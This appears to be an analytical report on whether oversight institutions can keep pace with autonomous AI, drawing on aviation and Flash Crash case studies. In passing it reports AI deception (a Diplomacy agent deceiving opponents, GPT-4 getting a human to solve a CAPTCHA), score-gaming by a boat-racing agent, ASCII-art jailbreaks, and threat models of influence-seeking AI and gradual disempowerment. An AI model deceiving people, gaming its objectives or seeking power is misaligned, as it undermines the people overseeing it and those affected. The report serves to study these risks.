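# Can institutions adapt in time to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions?

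## The argument and the terms it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, rank hospital patients by risk, trade securities and change the code of running software, often without anyone approving each action first. Societies took decades to make earlier dangerous technologies such as cars, drugs and aircraft tolerably safe, with the help of inspectors, accident investigators, courts, insurers and a public that had learned roughly what to expect. Whether the same kinds of institution can adapt to AI in time is a disputed question in AI governance, the field that studies how laws, companies and public bodies direct and restrain the technology.

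Pessimists point out that AI systems sometimes go wrong in ways unlike human error or ordinary mechanical breakdown, so existing checks miss the fault. They add that developers keep replacing the systems, so what an inspector or a judge learned about last year's version may not hold for this year's. Their critics reply that serious failures are hard to miss, or that organisations adopt AI slowly enough in risky work to have time to learn.

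### Five premises and two conclusions

The pessimists' case comes in pieces, from essays on machine error, from legal scholarship and from writing on long-run AI risk. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Organisations are giving AI systems authority to act in work where mistakes can kill people or ruin them.
2. Some of the ways in which these systems fail are unfamiliar to the people and rules that oversee them.
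3. Handing over such work safely takes monitoring, liability rules and a practical intuition for when to rely on the system.
4. Monitoring, liability rules and intuition grow mainly out of experience of failures.
5. That experience builds up more slowly than organisations hand over authority.

The weaker conclusion is that institutions adapt too late. For some years, AI systems hold authority over high-stakes work before the protections around them function, and people suffer harms that working protections would have prevented. The eventual outcome could still be good. Every new technology has had a gap like this, so the weaker conclusion matters only if the gap for AI is longer, or the harm during it worse, than societies have usually tolerated.

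The stronger conclusion, that adaptation never fully comes, does not follow from the five premises alone, because slow learning would eventually finish. It also requires turnover, meaning that before institutions have finished learning about one system, developers replace it with a version that may fail differently. An industry in which good protections arrived after some needless deaths, and then kept working as the technology changed, would support the weaker conclusion and count against the stronger one.

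### Handing over authority

Autonomy here means authority to act without a person approving each action first. An organisation grants this authority and can withdraw it. Moral philosophers after Kant use the word for a rational agent's capacity to live by principles it has reflectively endorsed, which no current AI system has. An article on AIhub warns against mixing the two senses. A company that blames an accident on its system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and deployed it.

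AI agents are the clearest case of AI being given autonomy. They are AI models connected to tools, and they carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that book travel, move money and negotiate terms. It also reports a legal argument that an agent's autonomy alone should leave no gap in responsibility when the agent does harm.

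*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition pushes organisations to keep granting AI systems autonomy before the protections are ready. A firm that keeps strict human control over investment or supply decisions will tend to lose to a firm that lets faster AI systems decide. The paper adds that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, while AI labour has few equivalent costs. This argument from incentives predicts the direction of change more than its speed. A firm that pays heavily for its system's mistakes has an incentive to keep more human control.

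Human oversight here means that a person can review, stop or correct a system's action in time to make a difference. Organisations often say that a person remains in charge, but a name on an organisation chart does not meet that standard. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an example from American health insurance. The insurer Cigna reportedly used a claim-review system called PXDX that let its physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A physician signed every denial, but probably had too little time to review the claim.

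### What makes a failure unfamiliar

A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong. A system can fail less often than the person it replaced and still fail in a way that no person does. An unfamiliar failure mode is one that the people who oversee a system and write the rules for it have not encountered and would not predict from human or mechanical error.

The best-known account of the difference is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025). It starts from the checks people have invented against one another's errors. Casinos rotate their dealers because their attention fades. Hospital staff write on the limb the surgeon is to operate on, and count the instruments afterwards. Bookkeepers enter each sum twice, and appeal courts review trial courts' decisions.

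Checks on human decisions work because human errors follow patterns. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and make more of them when they are tired or distracted. Their mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong. They usually show signs of ignorance too, and someone who can't do calculus will often admit it. An examiner who finds one mistake therefore learns where to look for others, and a manager can tell from a colleague's hesitation when to ask for a second opinion.

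Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn patterns from enormous quantities of writing and use them to produce text. According to Schneier and Sanders, many of the models' mistakes come at seemingly random times and are spread fairly evenly over subjects. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and the wording is equally confident in either case. A business that wants a model's help with a plan therefore has to test more than whether it can analyze what makes a product profitable. Somebody also has to check that the model will keep using the concept of money correctly, which no one would think to check with a human consultant.

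The argument has substantial qualifications, because many of the models' faults resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a question can produce very different answers from a model, but opinion pollsters see the same effect in people. Models favor names that were common in their training data, which resembles the human habit of reaching for whatever comes to mind first. Some lose track of material in the middle of a long document, as readers do, and developers had already reduced that fault with suitable training. The tricks that get a model to break its developer's rules are often ones that con artists use on people, such as posing as someone else or passing the request off as a joke. Other tricks would not fool a person. One group got answers to dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed characters.

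So failures can be more or less unfamiliar, and Schneier and Sanders suggest two ways to make them less so. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising unintelligible errors more heavily than intelligible ones. Or institutions could build new checks suited to machines, such as asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would not tolerate. Asking a model to check its own work helps to an extent, though it may then give a plausible but false explanation of its error. The essay relies on examples, not counts of errors, and describes the models of early 2025. It makes a good case that some failures are unfamiliar, which is all that premise 2 requires, but it doesn't estimate what share of failures are.

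*Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024), a law review article on rare and extreme harms from AI, extends the premise from odd answers to unexpected behaviour. Developers observe only the abilities they test for, so others, including dangerous ones, can go undetected. An agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy turned out to deceive its human opponents. OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep machines out. Overseers also cannot assume that a better model is safer in every respect, since researchers found more powerful language models less truthful than weaker ones on certain questions. Kolt's examples are old by the standards of the field. Researchers caught several of them in testing, before anyone came to harm, which is somewhat reassuring but depends on testers checking for the right things.

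### What institutions have to learn

Premise 3 names three protections. Monitoring is the means of noticing, recording, reporting and investigating what a deployed system does. Liability is the legal rules that determine who pays for a harm or is punished for it. Practical intuition, at its best, is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system where it is dependable and checking it elsewhere.

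Monitoring, responsibility and expectations all depend on past failures. An engineer designing a log will choose badly what to record if nobody knows what tends to go wrong. Courts mostly settle who pays after somebody has been harmed and sued. People adjust their trust when they see a system err, although experiments are needed to show how well they do this with AI. The adaptation lag is the time from the first appearance of a failure mode until monitoring for it works, responsibility for it is settled and expectations about it are accurate. Measuring the lag in a real case requires the dates when the system received its authority, when the failure first occurred, when someone noticed, when a remedy was in place and when a court or regulator settled who was responsible. It also requires knowing whether the developer had replaced the system by then, because if so, the lesson may be about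 a system no longer in use.

Premise 4 includes the word "mainly" because institutions can also prepare. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues that designers have to reduce risk in advance if a technology is likely to cause serious harm before anyone can build after-the-fact remedies. It also concedes that people are bad at predicting complex social events, which limits how far foresight can replace experience. Kolt proposes that regulators prepare without predicting the particular failure. They can use several unrelated safeguards, choose ones that still work as use grows, keep trying new ones, and give worst cases more weight in cost-benefit analysis, much as hospitals prepare for epidemics of unknown diseases. The more an institution does this, the less it depends on having seen a failure before, and the weaker premise 4 is for that institution.

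The Stanford Law School post identifies another source of delay, which would remain even if every failure were familiar. One more AI decision costs almost nothing, but holding someone accountable for it requires a person to examine the particular case. Each disputed diagnosis or refused benefit needs its own review, even when the system produced it in bulk. The post proposes measuring "accountability elasticity", the degree to which an institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear complaints and correct errors grows with its use of AI. An institution can work out, without waiting for an accident, who would review the additional decisions and who could stop the system if its use rose a hundredfold. However, the post offers no measurements, and its claim that accountability grows only when someone deliberately builds it seems plausible but untested.

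The worry is common. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), the vast majority of the technology experts who answered a survey called for a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure", with institutions in the lead. Their agreement is evidence of concern among people who follow the subject, but not of how long the infrastructure would take to build.

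### Older versions of the worry

Much of this argument predates AI. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980), a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control, in which a society can easily change a technology while it is new but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, describes the same difficulty as one of information and time, and notes that often only a technology's developers have early knowledge of it. Lawyers have a related idea called the "pacing problem", which the encyclopedia entry *Collingridge dilemma* defines as the increasing inability of laws and regulations to keep up with technological innovation.

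Collingridge thought that people decide about new technology in ignorance, so he recommended decisions that they can reverse, correct and adjust, rather than better forecasting. In one respect, AI is the flexible kind of technology he wanted, because a developer can update a model for all its users at once, which no one could do with a motorway or a reactor. But hospitals and firms are harder to change once they have reorganised their work around an AI system and dismissed the people who used to do it.

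Ease of updating also leads to turnover, as new AI systems replace old ones. This has no real counterpart in Collingridge's dilemma. In his account, knowledge about a technology arrives late but remains valid, whereas knowledge about AI may become outdated. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how regulators built their tools over the past decade around predictive AI, which scores or classifies, for instance by estimating whether a borrower will repay. Generative AI, which produces text and images, differs in its training, output and supply chain, and many of the features regulators had relied on lose their relevance. This change from one kind of AI to another is an extreme case of turnover. A reader commenting on Schneier and Sanders's essay described a more ordinary case, in which the newest models will be making different mistakes by the time people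 have adapted to those of one generation.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported crimes or profit, instead of the goals people care about. For a while people spot the distortions, improve the measures and add restrictions. As the systems grow more complex, this work becomes too hard for people to do unaided, and they hand it over to AI as well. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them really are getting richer. In a second scenario, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well for as long as that helps them. Christiano adds that if developers are good at stopping small failures early, society may see no medium-sized ones, and so get no clear warning before a very large one. He considers both scenarios plausible, but says he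 does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems.

Kulveit and colleagues make the boldest claim, that humanity could lose its influence in an "effectively irreversible" way, even without malicious AI. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over most of that work, the need disappears, and votes, strikes and purchases lose much of their force. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to respond to its citizens. Because each system influences the others, people could not easily use politics to recover their economic position, or use economic power to recover their political influence. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this.

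The stronger conclusion above is that institutions never finish learning how the current systems fail. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a different and much larger claim, which is about power rather than knowledge. People could lose power even while understanding perfectly well what was happening to them. The two claims overlap on regulation, which *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts will fall behind AI development. Someone can accept that institutions will always be somewhat behind and still reject the idea that they will lose control for good.

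### Would anyone fail to notice?

An obvious objection is that people will notice when AI systems fail. Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023) tells stories in which the world tries to avert disaster and fails, and a reader commented that they seemed improbable. If self-driving cars crashed, or AI-written code brought down a company's website, people would see it. If someone told an AI to make money and it stole, the bank that lost the money would call the police. The reader asked for one type of task that people would often give to AI and whose drawbacks everyone would miss for months or years.

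Karnofsky replied that as systems improve, their users will mostly see tasks done well, and done faster when people interfere less. They will see almost no drawbacks, even if drawbacks exist. He compared this to programmers who cut corners and leave faults that surface much later, if at all, and to officials who seem loyal while they plan a coup. He also expected that good regulation would often take longer to write than the whole episode would take to unfold. The reader answered that a coup requires foresight and concealment, which ordinary training would not produce by accident. Karnofsky thought more ambitious uses of AI would make such abilities likely.

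They did not settle that point, but the weaker conclusion does not depend on it. The reader's own example of an innocent bug shows why. Suppose developers train a website-building model on the ratings of human evaluators who all have screens of normal size, and the model's pages display incorrectly on other screens. The evaluators approve the pages, and the model keeps producing the fault after release. The check fails without any scheming, because none of the evaluators has a screen that shows the fault. The objection is strong for crashes and thefts, where a victim complains at once, but much weaker where the harm is spread thinly or the person harmed cannot tell that a machine made a mistake. Noticing a problem is also only the first step in adapting to it. Karnofsky's reader was probably right that some people must have spotted the extreme videos in their recommendations as soon as they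 appeared, but spotting them did not give anyone the authority or the means to change the recommendations.

The Covid-19 pandemic provoked a related argument among AI safety researchers in 2020. Many of them had hoped that AI would develop gradually, over years, because society would then have time to learn from early problems, heed warnings and agree that there was a danger. One researcher observed that the pandemic had offered all of these advantages and that most institutions had wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, a related virus, but did not apply the lessons to a disease that spread differently. Western countries had at least a month's notice, but few used it to stock up on protective equipment. In March, people were still dismissing the disease as no worse than flu.

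A colleague doubted that the comparison with Covid applied to AI. Most institutions acted within about two months, the colleague argued, which was too slow for a virus but would be ample for AI if the decisions stretched over years. Developers can also keep a faulty system out of use, an option nobody has with a new disease. And the pandemic brought new problems, while the underlying causes of AI misbehaviour should stay much the same as systems grow more powerful. Others objected to this last point because institutions had also failed at problems they understood well, such as expanding testing. The colleague conceded this about Covid but kept the rest of the argument. The researcher who had started the discussion later noted that governments reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, and took this as a sign that institutions get better with practice at responding to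 warnings that resemble earlier ones.

One pandemic is limited evidence about AI, but the exchange suggested that the crux may be how to count failures. A program that researchers had trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle for bonuses and never finish the race. Treating this as a fault of one game teaches almost nothing about the next system, but the more general lesson, that a system will exploit a badly chosen score, may hold for decades. If institutions can learn such general lessons, turnover destroys much less of what they know.

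### A toy model of turnover

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates the role of turnover. It is this report's own, and its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose every release of a system has the same number of failure modes. Each new release keeps a share *s* of the old ones, whether or not anyone knew about them, and the rest are new and unknown. Between one release and the next, institutions discover a share *d* of those still unknown. Write *k* for the share that institutions know about on the day of a release. By the end of that release's life they know *k* + *d*(1 − *k*), and only the share *s* of this carries over, so that

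next *k* = *s*[*k* + *d*(1 − *k*)].

Starting from complete ignorance with *s* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, the share known goes from 0 to 40%, then 56%, then 62%, and levels off. The level at which it settles is the value that reproduces itself from one release to the next:

*k* = *sd* / (1 − *s*(1 − *d*)).

| Share kept (*s*) | Share discovered (*d*) | Known at each new release | Known just before the next one |
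|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 78% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 90% | 95% |
| 1 | any above 0 | 100% | 100% |

The share known at release reaches 100% only if *s* = 1, meaning that new versions bring no new ways of failing. Better investigation alone cannot achieve this, because even institutions that discovered everything between releases would know only the share *s* on the day of the next one. In this model, the stronger conclusion is therefore true whenever there is any turnover, but it may matter little, since knowing 90% or 95% may be enough. Longer gaps between releases help if each release changes as much as before. If developers instead save up two rounds of changes and ship them together, the share known on release day in the second row of the table falls from 67% to 57%, though institutions then have twice as long to catch up.

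The model treats all failure modes as equally severe, so it does not distinguish a system whose unknown faults are misspellings from one whose unknown faults are fatal. It also ignores fixes. A developer who removes the known faults before the next release has made the system safer, but a larger share of the remaining faults will be unknown, so the model can make progress look like decline. The values of *s* and *d* also depend on how finely one counts, as the boat race shows. Finally, the model does not establish whether incomplete knowledge is good enough. Doctors prescribe new medicines before every rare side effect is known, and they are often right to, because the illness is worse and because there is a system for reporting what goes wrong.

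## Aircraft automation: decades of learning, then the Boeing 737 MAX

Commercial aviation is probably the best example of an industry that learned to use a dangerous technology safely, and many of its lessons were about automation. In 2024 Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight. It was about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77, one in 750,000 in 1978–87, one in 1.3 million in 1988–97, one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and one in 7.9 million in 2008–17. The risk fell more than twentyfold, but this took forty years, and in most decades it only roughly halved.

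The improvement came partly from better engines and navigation, and partly from institutions that make changes after accidents. Regulators have to approve a design before it carries passengers, a step called type certification. Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, including many they will never face. Flight recorders preserve instrument readings and cockpit sound, so investigators can study a crash even when nobody survives.

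The investigators are independent of the airline and the manufacturer, and their job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Under an international agreement known as Annex 13, the country where the aircraft crashed leads the inquiry and others assist. Indonesia and Ethiopia therefore led the two investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, with American support. *Investigation of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes that support.

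Fatal crashes are too rare for the industry to learn everything it needs from them, so it also collects reports of near misses. Under a US scheme that began in 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report confidentially to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. Without such protection, the people who know most about a mistake often have the strongest reason not to report it.

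### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the French investigators on how the accident began. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections against pilot error. The captain had left the cockpit, so two co-pilots took over. Their control inputs put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.

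On Air France Flight 447, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it (AVweb, *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*). The chief investigator said they never understood they were in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012). They had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude (Occupational Health & Safety, *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training*, 2012). The autopilot normally handled that flying, and did it well, so they first had to do it themselves at night, in turbulence, with unreliable instruments. Researchers have a related worry that doctors will lose skills while working with AI.

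The flight had human oversight by the definition used so far, because two qualified pilots could immediately override the automation. But they lacked an accurate idea of what the aircraft would do once the automation stopped.

AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew the probes were deficient, and that work to modify the aircraft began two days before the crash. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and confirmed that the failure was severe, but decided not to require replacement. Monitoring had identified the weak component, but this did not lead anyone to prepare crews for its failure.

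Searchers took two years to recover the recorders, which still worked, according to FlightGlobal. The final report came out in July 2012, three years after the crash, with 25 new safety recommendations, including better cockpit design and pilot training. Airlines keep the same aircraft for decades, so the recommendations could still protect many aircraft and pilots, but three years would be a long wait for a lesson about software that changes every few months.

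### What the MCAS software did

The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about its judgments of motive, but its technical history rests largely on Boeing's records and on accident investigations.

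Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its thirteenth model. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added a program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

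MCAS used only one of the two sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, the program pushed down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally, and did so again after the pilots corrected it. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error, and Boeing had an alert to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed. But more than 80% of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020.

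Boeing counted on pilots to handle a misfire like any other runaway stabiliser, an emergency they had trained for, by cutting power to the stabiliser. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumed in its guidance that pilots would react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, which the rules did not require.

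In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds, but did not repeat its analysis of possible failures. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible agreed without knowing about the redesign. As a result, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

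Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required such training. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

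MCAS was conventional software, and an engineer could foresee its fault. In 2015 a Boeing employee authorised to check designs on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The fault was unfamiliar mainly to pilots and the regulator, because Boeing had not told them enough to predict it. AI may add failures that even the developer cannot foresee, but the MAX crashes happened without any failure of that kind.

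### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, which caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had used the switches.

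The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft, as Lion Air flight 610, with no way of knowing the remedy the previous crew had found. MCAS activated more than twenty times, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA quickly worked out what had happened. Eight days after the crash it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser, and it had already decided that Boeing must redesign MCAS. In December its staff estimated that if the software were left unchanged, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years, even with the directive in force. Those crashes would kill over 2,900 people. The staff expected a fix by July 2019, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying.

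That decision is easier to defend than a forecast of one crash every two years suggests, because the forecast was for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only 387 were in service even by March 2019. If the risk rose in proportion to the fleet, the estimate implied a chance of only a few percent that another MAX would crash before July. The estimate's weakness was the FAA staff's assumption that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond correctly. Of the two crews that had already met the fault in service, one had lost the aircraft and the other had needed help from a passenger in the spare seat. Two flights are a tiny sample, but if the analysts had assumed that half of crews would fail, the estimated risk would have been fifty times higher, and a second crash before July more likely than not.

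On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had again failed, and MCAS had activated four times. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

The last section's objection, that people will notice serious failures, is correct about the MAX, but noticing the first crash did not prevent a second. The FAA understood the main cause of the first crash in about a week, yet it did not ground the plane for another four months, after the second crash had killed 157 more people. Less than a month before that crash, FAA officials had told members of Congress that the first was a "one-off" and put most of the blame on the pilots.

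### The redesign and the courts

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited MCAS's force so that pilots can always override it with the control column. These changes are simple, and in November 2018 a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that they might take six weeks. Regulators then found other safety problems in the aircraft. The FAA did not let the MAX return to service until November 2020, and required simulator training for MAX pilots.

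Courts took much longer. In 2021 Boeing admitted sole responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in an agreement with most of the victims' families, who in return gave up claims for punitive damages. The later trials and settlements have been about how much to pay each family, according to Rosenblatt in *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of Boeing 737 Max crash victim*. The first jury awarded more than $28 million in November 2025, and the second $49.5 million in May 2026. A third awarded $29 million in August 2026, as CP24 reported in *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). At that trial the victim's widow heard Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom for the first time, according to Finn (2026) in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. Two lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash were still open, according to the Greek outlet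 Newsbeast in *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια στη χήρα*.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Boeing in 2021 with misleading the regulator, but agreed not to pursue the charge if the company met certain conditions. In 2024 they decided that the company had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. Prosecutors then made a new deal and asked to drop the charge. O'Connor allowed this in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, though he said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

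To resolve the criminal case, Boeing agreed to a $243.6 million fine, another $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and in May declined to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*.

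| Stage | 737 MAX |
|---|---|
| Authority given | FAA certificate in March 2017, first passengers in May 2017 |
| Failure first appeared in service | 28 October 2018 |
| Regulator understood it | Early November 2018 |
| Remedy | Grounding in March 2019, return with new software in November 2020 |
| Responsibility | Admitted for the Ethiopian crash in 2021, two lawsuits still open in August 2026 |
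| System replaced by then? | Software redesigned, same aircraft type in service |

Engineers and regulators produced a working remedy in about two years, so airlines could fly a safer aircraft without waiting for the courts, which were still not quite finished after more than seven. The lawsuits compensated families, but the industry learned little about MCAS from the trials over the Ethiopian crash, because Boeing had already accepted responsibility and the juries only had to decide how much it should pay.

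### Which of aviation's advantages does AI have?

Airlines fly many aircraft of a few designs, so one investigation can protect hundreds of them. AI shares some of this advantage because many products run on models from a few developers, and investigating a fault in one model may help every product that uses it. But companies connect the same model to different tools and give it different permissions, which makes each deployment partly a new system. A fault that produces an odd sentence in a chatbot might delete records when the model controls a database.

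The pace of change is much less favourable for AI. Boeing produced thirteen models of the 737 in fifty years, whereas AI developers may replace a model within months. In the last section's toy model, a high share of aviation's failure modes carry over from one release to the next. Yet Boeing got a dangerous new function into a familiar aircraft by presenting it as a small addition, so slow change helps only if somebody examines the changes.

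AI should have an advantage over aviation in recorded data. Air France 447's flight recorders lay on the seabed for almost two years, while an AI company can keep its logs on a server and search them the same day. But outside investigators need a legal right to the logs, and a record of what a model did may not show why it did it. The cause is much clearer when a flight recorder shows a faulty sensor.

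Aviation also benefits from a shared interest in safety. Pilots die in the crashes they fail to prevent, and a crash frightens passengers away from the whole industry. A company that uses AI to screen patients or refuse claims may lose little when the AI is wrong, and the people harmed may never find out. Companies whose AI drives cars or flies aircraft are closer to the airlines' position. However, the Southwest contract shows that a shared interest in safety can coexist with a large financial incentive to avoid training.

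Legislators can copy these institutions instead of inventing them, which is the best reason to think that adapting to AI need not take the forty years that aviation took. They could give an independent body the power to investigate serious AI failures, require companies to keep logs, and protect employees who report near misses. Withdrawing a faulty model from every user is also technically easier than grounding a fleet. All this could plausibly take a few years, since much of aviation's delay came from working out what the institutions should be.

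Copying aviation's institutions would not copy the knowledge they have collected, though. Investigators learned about icing, stalls and surprised pilots from particular accidents, and AI investigators would start with far fewer accidents to study. Aviation's safety system was also mature when it approved the MAX. After the Lion Air crash, both Boeing and the FAA reviewed how the company had certified MCAS and concluded that it had broken no rules. A country that copied those rules for AI would probably respond faster after the first disaster, but to prevent that disaster it would also need to make developers hand over results like the test pilot's ten-second response, which Boeing was free to withhold.

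## Automated trading: the 2010 Flash Crash and its safeguards

Financial markets let computers act on their own earlier than most other high-stakes fields did. Around 2000, people still executed most US share trades, on an exchange floor or by telephone. By 2010, automated systems executed nearly all of them, and the fastest exchanges handled an order in less than a thousandth of a second, according to Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator (Schapiro 2010, *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure*). Many of the trading programs followed simple fixed rules and would not count as AI today, but they traded without a person approving each order, and too fast for anyone to step in.

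In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes, then regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained the fall or the recovery.

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary. Worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down on May 6, and buyers were becoming scarce. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

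At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the contracts sold in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale of this kind, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

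The program sold faster when trading was heavy, as if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within moments, probably bought many of the first contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then traded the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, even though no new buyer had appeared. In about 15 seconds on 6 May, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

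The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, the only place where the contract trades, stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened with an auction (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*). The price steadied and began to rise. Waddell & Reed's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its order as the market recovered.

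Trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy had programs that paused after a sharp price movement so staff could check for faulty data or a disaster they had not heard about. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but so many paused at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. Orders to sell at any price then went through at "stub quotes", placeholder offers of perhaps a penny a share that market makers posted to satisfy a rule and never expected anyone to accept. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes, according to an account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

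After the market closed, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. An investor who had sold at 55% below that level had to bear the loss. Because the exchanges chose the 60% threshold after trading ended, nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand.

### The dispute over the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to a very large automated sale in an already nervous market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported Waddell & Reed's objection that its order was only about 1% of the day's E-mini trading and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. But the company executed the order in twenty minutes, so the day's total is a poor comparison.

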